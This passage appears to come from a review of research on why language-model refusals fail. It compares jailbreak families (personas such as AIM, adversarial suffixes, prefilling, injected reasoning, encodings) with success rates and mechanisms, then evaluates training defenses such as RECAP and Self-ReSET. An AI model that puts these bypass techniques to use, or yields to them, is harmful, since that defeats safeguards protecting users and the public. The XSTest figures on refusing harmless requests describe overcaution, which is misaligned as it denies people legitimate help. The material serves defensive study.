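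Prefilling helps to tell these repairs apart because it sets the chance of starting a harmful answer to 1. A model trained on more varied prompts would still give a harmful answer to 95% of prefilled requests, compared with 5% for a model given recovery training. Testing a repaired model with and without prefilling shows which factor in the product the repair changed.

Mismatched generalization and competing objectives can both make a model more likely to start complying, so an attack's success doesn't show which one was responsible. To separate them, researchers can add prompts of the same form to the safety data, or keep the form and weaken the instruction that conflicts with refusing.

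A persona or adversarial suffix stays in the prompt after the answer begins, so it can raise both the chance that the model starts answering and the chance that it continues.

### Personas

Wei and colleagues took four persona prompts from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks in 2023. Each prompt already combined several attacks, including role-play, instructions to ignore the usual rules and a fixed label to put before the character's replies. The table shows the share of 32 harmful requests that got on-topic answers. The last column shows how Claude v1.3 responded to a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", in the same persona framing.

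| Persona prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Claude on the harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% | Refused |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% | Answered |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% | Answered |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% | Refused |

On a separate set of 317 harmful requests, the AIM persona succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4. Claude refused all 349 harmful requests that came with this persona, including these 317.

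Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. If that training taught Claude to reject prompts that look like a jailbreak persona, then its safety data covered the surface form of those prompts. Or Claude could have resolved the conflict between goals by learning to put safety ahead of instructions to stay in character.

Claude refused the harmless question under AIM and Evil Confidant, which suggests that it was reacting to the prompt's surface form, since nothing in the question called for a refusal. Under Developer Mode, Claude answered the harmless question and refused all 32 harmful ones, so its response there evidently depended on the request as well as the persona. The difference may arise because AIM and Evil Confidant tell the model to be immoral or unethical, while Developer Mode asks it to have a personality and disregard content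 policy. Claude may have learned to reject immoral characters whatever the question. This is little more than a guess, because each persona was tested with only one harmless question.

Claude's refusal also doesn't show that it mistook the question for a harmful one. A summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model may internally classify an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. A persona could trigger the refusal without changing how the model classifies the question.

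The evidence from GPT-4 is clearer. When the Evil Confidant persona came in the user's message, GPT-4 refused every harmful request but answered the harmless question, so it had not simply learned to reject the persona. When Wei and colleagues moved the persona to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, GPT-4 answered 53% of the harmful requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 88%.

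This fits competing objectives if training gives instructions in the system prompt more weight, because the persona then competes more strongly with refusal. But it also fits mismatched generalization if the safety data contained jailbreak personas in users' messages and few in system prompts. Keeping the persona in the system prompt but making its instructions less forceful would help to tell the two explanations apart. The attack should weaken if the cause is competing objectives, but there is little reason to expect that if the safety data simply had too few examples of personas in system prompts.

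All four personas worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, whereas double encoding worked far better on GPT-4. Weaker models can still play a character, so they aren't protected from personas the way they are from codes they can't read. GPT-4 also had more safety training, and OpenAI reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Better training can evidently make personas less successful, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did so by covering more of them or by strengthening refusal in general.

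Chua and colleagues' measurements of internal activations suggest a conflict of goals, since the persona they tested suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. This result depends on where in the network they measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two signals are closely aligned around layer 12 and separate only in the late layers, so it would have been hard to distinguish recognition of harm from refusal in the middle of the network. Chua and colleagues also plotted only the persona prompts that succeeded. Comparing these with prompts that failed would show whether the refusal signal separates success from failure.

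After being trained to activate both signals together, the Llama model activated both on persona prompts, as it does on plain harmful requests. This fits the explanation that the model had recognized the harm all along and only the link to refusal was weak. But the training also included ordinary refusal examples, so it could have improved the model's handling of personas in other ways.

A better test would pair both immoral and harmless characters with both harmful and harmless requests. A model that had learned to reject persona prompts by their form would refuse even harmless questions when asked to play a cheerful pirate. A model that had resolved the conflict would play the pirate, answer the harmless questions and refuse the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues' single question covers only a small part of this comparison.

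### Adversarial suffixes

Qi and colleagues relate adversarial suffixes to output drift, arguing that a compliant opening is enough to get past shallow alignment. Most of these suffixes are unreadable, so they might also seem to be an extreme case of an unfamiliar prompt.

#### Unfamiliar text is not enough

If unfamiliarity were enough to weaken refusal, any meaningless string should do so. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this inside a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using a signal they call the refusal direction, which Chua and colleagues later adopted. Removing this signal made a range of open models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the signal added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

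Arditi and colleagues tested 128 harmful instructions on the Qwen model, each one unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. The length and strangeness of the added text therefore can't explain the drop, although the experiment covers only one suffix and one model.

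The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they drew mainly on it instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. Arditi and colleagues point out that earlier work found that suffixes leave a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Both findings can be right if harm and refusal are separate signals. The model would then still represent the harm, but the heads that produce refusal would no longer receive enough information about it.

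*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks a model's activations down into many separate features and also finds that suffixes suppress features linked to refusal. The standard method of finding suffixes didn't work on either of the study's two models, so its experiments used a published collection instead. How well suffixes work varies with the model.

Success rates also vary with the attack method. On HarmBench, Arditi and colleagues list success rates of 28% to 36% against Meta's Llama 2 models for suffixes tailored to each request, and less than 1% for jailbreaks written by people. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tailored suffixes succeeded 79.5% of the time and the human-written jailbreaks 28.4%. A model can therefore resist almost every familiar jailbreak in a test and still have weaknesses that an automated search will find.

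#### What recovery training changes

Qi and colleagues' recovery training included no adversarial suffixes, but it still made them less effective. The suffixes' success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the 330 requests used in the prefilling tests. Output drift therefore explains at least part of the attack's success, in the sense that better recovery prevents some harmful answers. As the worked example shows, this result doesn't explain why the model started to comply.

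Both tests used the same 330 requests, so their results can be roughly compared. Recovery training cut the success rate of prefilling by a factor of 13 to 18, depending on the length of the supplied text. If it had cut the chance of continuing after a suffix by the same factor without changing the chance of starting, suffixes would have succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time, rather than the 18.4% observed.

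So a suffix probably does more than start the answer. It may also make the model less able to recover, which a prefilled opening on an otherwise plain request would not do. Alternatively, the openings that follow a suffix may differ from those in the recovery examples. A suffix search run against the retrained model could also have found strings that work specifically on that model.

#### Effects after the opening

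Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) provide direct evidence that suffixes affect what happens after the opening in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, using about 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions. Although the search had tailored each suffix to a single instruction, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the other instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

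Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information in 1,000 successful attacks from the adversarial suffix to the special markers between the user's message and the reply. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking the flow from the suffix to other parts of the text, including the compliant opening, stopped only some of them.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the blocked attacks failed only because the model no longer began with an agreeable word. When they forced it to begin with one, nearly all the attacks still failed. Even with a longer compliant opening, blocking the flow to the markers stopped more than 60% of otherwise successful attacks for most suffixes.

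In the product formula, the suffix raises both the chance that the model starts to comply and the chance that it continues. Prefilling the reply also worked better when a suffix was added to the prompt than when a string of punctuation was added. If only a compliant opening mattered, the suffix would have made no difference, because the prefilled reply already supplied one.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction and copied the attention outputs at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, so the effect of a suffix depends largely on a few positions just before the reply.

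At the last of those positions, successful suffixes supplied most of the information coming from the prompt, and the harmful instruction supplied very little. The suffixes had more than 1.5 times the influence of other additions, including random text, formatting instructions and handwritten demands for a compliant opening. Suffixes with more influence also tended to work on more instructions (correlation 0.55). This relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so the strong influence was not just a result of attacks succeeding.

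An adversarial suffix seems to interfere with the process that normally turns a harmful instruction into a refusal, and none of the three explanations describes this well. Competing objectives fits poorly because the suffix, unlike a persona, doesn't give the model an understandable goal that outweighs safety. Unfamiliarity alone isn't enough, because random strings don't have the same effect. Output drift explains why a compliant opening is a useful target for the search, but not why the suffix still matters after the model has produced one. Safety training may have left the refusal process easy to disrupt, since it probably contained no examples in which meaningless text took up so much of the model's attention.

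This account suggests a different kind of repair. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the markers to a tenth of their strength, with no further training:

| Model | Suffix success before | Suffix success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The starting rates are equal because Ben-Tov and colleagues selected the attacks for each model. Scores on tests of knowledge and helpfulness fell by at most about two percentage points. Changing the attention links stopped most of the attacks without adding prompts to the safety data, practising recovery or altering the model's goals. The result supports Ben-Tov and colleagues' account of how suffixes work inside the model, but it doesn't show which part of training left the model vulnerable.

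### The same words in the prompt and in the reply

Injected reasoning is prefilling applied to the start of the model's reasoning instead of the start of its visible answer. Either form of prefilling is hard to compare with attacks on the prompt when the wording differs as well as the position.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, kept the wording the same. For each harmful request, another model wrote a short passage that sounded like the beginning of a plan to comply. Li and colleagues put the passage either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's output, and tested both positions on 32 open models. The figures below are increases in the average attack success rate, in percentage points, for the more strongly worded passages:

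| Position of the passage | Models answering directly | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Start of the output | 41.4 | 34.6 |

Gaps in the range of training prompts can't easily explain this difference. The request and the added words are the same in both positions, and when the passage is in the output, the prompt is just the original request. Output drift predicts the result because the model has to continue from a bad prefix. The competing-objectives explanation also predicts it, because a plan to comply makes further compliance a more plausible continuation when the model appears to have written the plan itself.

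Li and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to treat text after the assistant marker as their own earlier output, and text before it as a possible instruction to evaluate. They also give a mathematical argument that harmful text matters more at the start of the output. That conclusion follows almost immediately from their assumption that the model pays attention almost entirely to the last few tokens, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

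Researchers could separate output drift from competing objectives by varying how strongly the supplied opening commits the model to an answer. If the model complies because it tends to continue text plausibly, a neutral opening should be much less effective than a promise to give instructions. If it has never been trained to refuse after its first few tokens, almost any opening that replaces the usual refusal should make it more likely to comply. Wei and colleagues' neutral greeting had little effect on GPT-4, but GPT-4 wrote that greeting itself when instructed to, so the experiment didn't test the effect of supplied text.

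Among commercial models, adding the passage raised the success rate on AdvBench from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues used Claude's prefilling feature, so the low figure suggests that training can make a model resist this type of supplied opening. Such an opening contains agreement to help but no harmful details, so it is an easier test than the long harmful prefixes that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. The rate for GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, but Li and colleagues tested it through an ordinary chat interface, which may have treated the passage as an earlier message instead of the start of an unfinished reply.

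The results for injected reasoning show some recovery. These are averages for nine open reasoning models on SORRY-Bench:

| Position of the passage | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe final answer |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| Start of the reasoning | 26.0% | 16.6% |

Injected reasoning made unsafe reasoning almost four times as common but only about doubled the share of unsafe answers. Sometimes a model continued a harmful plan and then refused before the final answer. Li and colleagues found that their automated judge sometimes flagged reasoning as unsafe when it merely discussed the harm, so the figures for reasoning may be too high.

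Some models could recover when they had room to reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe responses on AdvBench when the passage came at the start of its reasoning, but 35.2% of its responses were unsafe when the passage came at the start of its answer, with no reasoning before it. Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models show that reasoning can also lead a model into a harmful answer. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on how the model has learned to use it.

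### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares the explanations across seven attack families. "Silent" means that the explanation gives no reason to expect the attack to work but is consistent with it working. The mismatched generalization column gives predictions for the version of that explanation that concerns prompts.

| Attack family | Output drift | Mismatched generalization | Competing objectives | Test that would help decide |
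|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings | Silent on why the answer starts | Predicts it, if the model can read the code | Silent | Add refusals in the code, and compare with adding equally many plain refusals |
| Rare languages | Silent on why the answer starts | Predicts it, if the model knows the language well | Silent | Make the same comparison, using judges who read the language |
| Personas | Silent on why the answer starts | Predicts it, if the safety data lacked such personas | Predicts it | Keep the character and remove the instructions to ignore rules |
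| Adversarial suffixes | Predicts it, through the compliant opening | Predicts it, but predicts against a large difference from random strings | Predicts it, through the compliant opening | Compare random strings, then block the suffix after a compliant opening |
| Prefilling | Predicts it | Predicts against it for plain requests | Predicts it | Move the words to the prompt, then try a neutral opening |
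| Long conversations | Predicts it, if earlier answers were already harmful | Predicts it, if the safety data contained mostly short conversations | Predicts it, if refusing would break with earlier cooperation | Replace the model's earlier answers with neutral text of the same length |
| Injected reasoning | Predicts it | Predicts against it for plain requests | Predicts it | Move the reasoning to the prompt, then replace it with neutral reasoning |

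Prefilling and injected reasoning are the strongest evidence against relying on prompt coverage alone, because they work on requests that the model normally refuses. They help much less in deciding between output drift and competing objectives. Encodings are the best evidence for mismatched generalization, if the model understands the code. For rare languages, researchers first need to establish that the attack works at all, because the success Nguyen and colleagues measured depended almost entirely on the scoring method.

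Long-conversation attacks are the least informative about why refusals fail. A user works towards a harmful request over many turns, so the prompt for each new reply includes the model's earlier answers. If those answers were partly harmful, the model may continue in the same direction, as it would after a bad prefix. But each reply also begins after a new assistant marker, and Zhang and colleagues found that inserting that marker could restore refusal even in the middle of a harmful answer. This is evidence against treating a long conversation as one continuous response.

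Replacing the model's earlier answers with neutral text would show whether they matter. If the attack still worked, the cause would more likely be the length of the conversation or something in the user's messages. If it stopped working, output drift and competing objectives would both remain possible. The model may be bad at returning to refusals after giving harmful answers, or it may favour a reply consistent with them.

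### A comparison of 56 techniques

Li and colleagues also compared 56 jailbreak techniques from two standard test sets, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, on eight models from seven families. They chose these models from 32 open models released up to December 2025. Role-play, instructions that manipulate the reply, and adversarial suffixes worked best, regardless of the model's size or design or whether it reasoned before replying.

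These results support the competing-objectives explanation. Wei and colleagues designed prefix injection and refusal suppression in 2023 to exploit conflicts between trained goals. Developers had more than two years to respond, but both attacks were still among the most effective instructions on much newer models. This doesn't prove the explanation, though, because Li and colleagues don't report results for matched controls such as a neutral greeting or inverted rules.

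The persona results are harder to reconcile with mismatched generalization. AIM was already popular on a public website in April 2023, but it still succeeded on every request in the comparison when used on four of the newer models: Gemma 3 27B, Ministral 3 14B, openPangu-Embedded 7B and Seed-OSS 36B. Either their developers left a famous jailbreak out of the safety data, or they included it and the training failed. Claude v1.3 resisted AIM completely in 2023, so a developer could make a model refuse this prompt.

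Suffixes fit the pattern less well. Some of the most effective ones in the comparison were transferred from attacks on other models. A suffix that exploited only an accidental weakness in one network should rarely work on another, so the transfer suggests that models share some of the vulnerability, possibly because they receive similar training and use similar markers before the reply. But the same class of attack had almost no success against GPT-4o in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, so training or other changes can block at least the known examples.

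Encodings worked unusually well on particular models, though they were not among the best attacks overall. On Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, Base64-based attacks, including one that encoded only the answer, raised the success rate by a factor of 4.4. Encoding only the answer had hardly worked on GPT-4. Mismatched generalization is consistent with such differences because each developer's safety data has different gaps. The weakness to encoded answers fits the broader version of this explanation, which covers responses as well as prompts.

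Two of the Base64 attacks that worked on the Qwen model combined encoding with a compliant opening, rules against refusing and style restrictions. They also raised the success rate against gpt-oss-20b by a factor of 4.1 when the model reasoned before answering. These results can't be attributed to the encoding alone. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, success with GPT-4 rose from 56% to 69% when they added style rules to a combination attack, and to 94% when they added a request for website content and further formatting rules. With Claude v1.3, the corresponding figures were 66%, 84% and 81%.

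Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and safety, and in most of the open model families, the larger models were more vulnerable. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not solve either of the problems they identified. But the overall scores use each model's worst result across the attacks with supplied passages, so they depend heavily on resistance to prefilling and don't show that larger models became more vulnerable because they could understand more kinds of prompt.

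Li and colleagues also didn't test conversations over several turns or attacks that adapt to the target model, so parts of the table remain untested. The ranking therefore applies to fixed, published prompts, which developers could have added to their training data. A persona may fail in such a test because the model resolves the conflicting instructions correctly or because it recognizes that particular prompt. Testing new personas with the same conflicting instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

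## Supervised and reinforcement learning tested on the same attacks

When supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use the same prompts, the range of prompts can't explain a difference in their results. So if refusals fail because of mismatched generalization, changing the method should do little for disguised requests that the training prompts don't cover. If they fail because of output drift, training on the model's own responses should help it recover from bad prefixes, but only if it still writes some during training. If they fail because of competing objectives, the result is harder to predict, because it depends on what training rewards and how often a safe answer conflicts with a plausible continuation.

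The closest comparisons use small open models, most of which began with weak safety training. These models produce many harmful responses for RL to learn from, whereas a model that already refuses nearly everything would produce few.

### Three methods on the same prompts

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) describes a training method called RECAP. Peng and Chen's team used two models, DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse wrongly, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained each model on this set separately by SFT, by plain RL with the DAPO algorithm, and by RECAP.

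RECAP is the same RL, except that the model has to continue from supplied reasoning on half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. For the harmful requests, this is 500 words of unsafe reasoning that a weaker model wrote. For the harmless requests, it is overcautious reasoning that leads towards a refusal. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to abandon the supplied reasoning to score well. Training uses only the tokens that the model writes itself, so the model isn't trained to produce the supplied reasoning.

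The first four rows for each model give the percentage of safe answers, and the XSTest row gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain disguised harmful requests. The prefilled test supplies unsafe reasoning from a different model than the one used in training.

| Model and test | Before | SFT | Plain RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
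| DSLlama-8B: direct requests | 57.8 | 73.5 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| DSLlama-8B: prefilled reasoning | 45.1 | 57.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| DSLlama-8B: WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| DSLlama-8B: Fortress | 60.8 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| DSLlama-8B: XSTest | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| DSQwen-14B: direct requests | 68.7 | 85.4 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| DSQwen-14B: prefilled reasoning | 49.2 | 59.1 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
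| DSQwen-14B: WildJailbreak | 34.4 | 70.0 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| DSQwen-14B: Fortress | 57.9 | 74.5 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| DSQwen-14B: XSTest | 96.0 | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

On DSLlama-8B, plain RL beat SFT by more than 20 points on both direct requests and prefilled reasoning. On disguised prompts, it beat SFT by only 1.3 points on WildJailbreak and trailed it by 5.4 on Fortress. DSQwen-14B showed much the same pattern, except that RL had a larger lead of 7.6 points on WildJailbreak. Both methods still improved greatly on the untrained models, so refusals carried over to disguised prompts to some extent.

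DSLlama-8B gave unsafe answers to 42% of direct requests before RL, so early in training it wrote plenty of bad reasoning itself. This may explain why RL improved its results on prefilled reasoning, although Qi and colleagues argued that models rarely encounter the harmful prefixes they would need to learn from during RL. Bad reasoning became rarer as the model improved. Peng and colleagues found that plain RL levelled off on prefilled reasoning, while RECAP came close to a perfect score within a few hundred updates.

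The way DAPO calculates its updates helps explain why plain RL stalls. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and response *i*, with reward $R_i$, is pushed up or down in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If all 16 responses earn the same reward, DAPO has nothing to compare and drops the prompt from that update. Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer is safe, and the model fails on a request once in a hundred tries. About 85% of the time, all 16 responses will be safe and the model will learn nothing from the request. If a bad prefix makes the model fail half the time, the 16 responses will almost always include both safe and unsafe ones.

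### Why bad prefixes help with disguised prompts

RECAP used the same prompts as plain RL but scored 12 to 18 points higher on the two sets of disguised requests, which supplied no reasoning to the model. Gaps in the training prompts therefore can't be the only limit on how well refusals carry over. If a harmful answer requires the model both to start complying and to continue, a model that recovers better can avoid some harmful answers even when the disguise works at first.

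The models' reasoning gives some support to this account. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model stopped to reconsider in 74.2% of its responses, compared with 43.9% for the plain RL model. In one Fortress prompt, circled letters hid the harmful part of the request. Both models decoded the letters, but the plain RL model went on to plan an answer, while the RECAP model objected that the request might be illegal and changed course. With prefilled reasoning, 68.9% of the RECAP model's first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the text it wrote, so it had not merely learned to object where the supplied text ended.

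The method works only if the supplied reasoning is unsafe. In a separate experiment on DSLlama-8B, plain RL scored 63.4 on WildJailbreak. Starting the model from unsafe reasoning on harmful requests raised the score to 89.5, while starting it from safe reasoning lowered the score to 33.9. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model given safe reasoning can earn the reward just by following it, so it never learns to begin safely or to correct itself.

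Models that recovered better from supplied prefixes did not always resist disguised prompts better. When a quarter of the harmful requests had bad prefixes, the score on prefilled reasoning rose from 87.5 to 95.2, but the WildJailbreak score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. When three quarters had them, the scores were 96.8 and 85.8. Resisting disguised prompts evidently takes more than the ability to reject obviously unsafe reasoning. It may take a general habit of rechecking the request partway through. When every harmful request had a bad prefix, the WildJailbreak score fell to 80.4, apparently because the model no longer practised starting safely by itself.

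#### Recovery by examples and recovery by reward

RECAP combines RL with practice at recovery, so its advantage over SFT could come from either. Peng and colleagues also tested Backtracking, an earlier method that teaches recovery through SFT and preference tuning. A model trained this way can write a special reset token when its answer goes wrong and then start again. Putting the four methods side by side for DSLlama-8B helps separate the two ingredients:

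| Training | Direct requests | Prefilled reasoning | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 |
| Backtracking (SFT and preference tuning) | 84.4 | 67.5 | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| Plain RL | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 |

Backtracking beat ordinary SFT on all four tests, but by only 2.4 and 4.3 points on the disguised prompts. Adding recovery practice to RL produced gains of 15.9 and 18.0 points there. Neither RL nor recovery practice seems to be enough alone, although Backtracking differs from RECAP in more than its training signal. It also allows only one restart and relies on the model to produce the reset token.

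#### Attacks that training did not include

Peng and colleagues then tried three kinds of unseen attack on DSLlama-8B. The code disguise came in three versions.

| Attack | Before | Plain RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code | 16.2–29.8 | 51.9–63.1 | 78.9–84.8 |
| Request rewritten inside a harmless scenario | 27.9 | 61.2 | 84.0 |
| Adversarial suffix | 30.2 | 71.0 | 88.1 |

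The comparison leaves out the SFT model, so we can't use it to compare SFT with RL. It does show that training from bad prefixes helps against more kinds of attack than those two sets of disguised prompts contain. Qi and colleagues' supervised recovery training also made suffix attacks less effective.

Two further tests interfered more heavily with the model's reasoning. In one, the attacker replaced all of the reasoning with unsafe text, so the model wrote only the answer. On DSLlama-8B, plain RL scored 70.3 and RECAP scored 98.1. In the other, the attacker let the model finish, told it to start over and inserted the unsafe reasoning again. After three rounds, plain RL scored 69.7 and RECAP scored 97.4. Peng and colleagues call both attacks adaptive, but the attacker follows a fixed script and doesn't search for weaknesses in the model being tested.

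### Learning from the model's own unsafe reasoning

The bad prefixes in RECAP come from another model and stay the same throughout training, so they may not resemble the mistakes that the trained model would make. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the prefixes from the model being trained. This resembles DAgger, but Self-ReSET has no expert to demonstrate the right action.

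Training alternates between collecting mistakes and practising on them:

1. The model answers ordinary prompts, and a separate guard model rates the safety of its reasoning at every token.
2. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, the program cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and saves the prompt and the unfinished reasoning in a buffer.
3. The next round takes its starting points from the buffer and uses new prompts only when the buffer is empty.
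4. The model continues from the saved reasoning. It earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request, or for a safe answer that isn't a refusal to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

The buffer holds at most 256 cases and discards the oldest first, so the saved mistakes stay similar to those the current model makes. Responses that began from a saved prefix don't go into the buffer, which prevents errors from compounding.

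On 2,935 pieces of reasoning labelled by GPT-4o, 94.2% of the pieces the guard flagged were unsafe, but its overall accuracy was 65.7%, which implies that it missed about a third of the unsafe ones. The buffer therefore contains mostly real mistakes, but probably too few subtle ones. In a later test, all the trained models were weak on reasoning that conceals its harmful purpose.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 3,000 plainly worded prompts, half of them harmful. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, except for XSTest, where it again shows how many harmless requests the model answered. STAR-1 is a small, carefully filtered SFT dataset. "Mixed" is a sample from 20 jailbreak methods, and "Generated" contains jailbreaks from a model trained to write them.

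| Model and test | Before | STAR-1 | Plain RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen-7B: StrongREJECT | 40.1 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| DS-Qwen-7B: HarmBench | 23.4 | 92.4 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| DS-Qwen-7B: WildJailbreak | 48.1 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DS-Qwen-7B: Mixed | 45.9 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 95.6 |
| DS-Qwen-7B: Generated | 44.8 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
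| DS-Qwen-7B: Fortress | 49.6 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| DS-Qwen-7B: XSTest | 91.2 | 73.6 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| DS-Llama-8B: StrongREJECT | 51.4 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| DS-Llama-8B: HarmBench | 30.1 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| DS-Llama-8B: WildJailbreak | 48.8 | 84.0 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| DS-Llama-8B: Mixed | 48.4 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 93.7 | 97.3 |
| DS-Llama-8B: Generated | 50.6 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
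| DS-Llama-8B: Fortress | 48.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| DS-Llama-8B: XSTest | 96.4 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B: StrongREJECT | 95.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | 63.3 | 98.3 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-8B: WildJailbreak | 56.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-8B: Mixed | 49.7 | 95.9 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B: Generated | 64.9 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 97.4 |
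| Qwen3-8B: Fortress | 48.9 | 72.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B: XSTest | 98.8 | 87.6 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

Self-ReSET had the best score on every set of jailbreaks for all three models. Its advantage over plain RL was small on direct requests and large on disguised ones, reaching 20.8 points on WildJailbreak for DS-Qwen-7B. The training prompts were plainly worded, so this advantage again seems to come from better recovery after a disguise has led the model to start complying.

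Self-ReSET also outperformed plain RL in a direct test of recovery, in which Zhang and colleagues gave models unsafe reasoning collected on WildJailbreak prompts and had them continue it. After 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave a safe answer 56.6% of the time with plain RL and 87.7% with Self-ReSET. After a full passage, the figures were 40.6% and 81.1%. DS-Qwen-7B recovered less often, with safe answers after a full passage only 11.5% of the time with plain RL and 39.7% with Self-ReSET.

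#### Conflicting results for RECAP

When Zhang and colleagues reran RECAP, it clearly improved DS-Llama-8B but not Qwen3-8B, where it scored slightly below plain RL on WildJailbreak and about the same on Fortress. In Peng and colleagues' own experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B, RECAP raised the WildJailbreak score from 80.7 to 90.7 and the Fortress score from 74.5 to 84.5.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at reasoning, prefixes from another model become less useful to it because they look less like its own mistakes. The Qwen3-4B result does not fit this explanation well, because those prefixes came from the same 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues used, and prefixes from a small Llama model worked nearly as well.

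The implementations also differed. RECAP's code was not yet public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, using different prompts and a pass-or-fail reward in place of a continuous safety score. The reward probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because Peng and colleagues still gained 9.3 points on WildJailbreak with a pass-or-fail reward on DSLlama-8B. Until someone runs both versions on the same Qwen model, it is hard to say whether RECAP fails on Qwen3-8B or only this reconstruction does.

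The table also doesn't prove that the source of the prefixes explains Self-ReSET's advantage, because the methods differ in other ways. RECAP supplies 500 words of unsafe reasoning, while Self-ReSET ends each prefix as soon as its guard detects a problem. Self-ReSET also keeps replacing its examples and gives them priority over ordinary prompts. Training a second model on Self-ReSET's saved prefixes, with everything else the same, would isolate the effect of a model learning from its own mistakes.

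### When curated examples beat plain RL

SFT did better than plain RL in several of these tests when its examples were good enough. STAR-1 contains about 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones, each with reasoning that refers to safety policies. SFT on STAR-1 beat plain RL on five of the six safety tests in the table for both DS-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and it led by 10.2 points on Fortress with Qwen3-8B. Plain RL won most of the comparisons only on DS-Llama-8B. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, SFT on STAR-1 also beat plain RL on Fortress, by about 10 points on one model and 11 on the other.

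Some of this safety came from refusing more requests that look suspicious, including harmless ones. DS-Qwen-7B answered 73.6% of XSTest's suspicious-looking but harmless requests after STAR-1 training and 95.2% after plain RL. The gap was 6 points on DS-Llama-8B and about 11 on Qwen3-8B.

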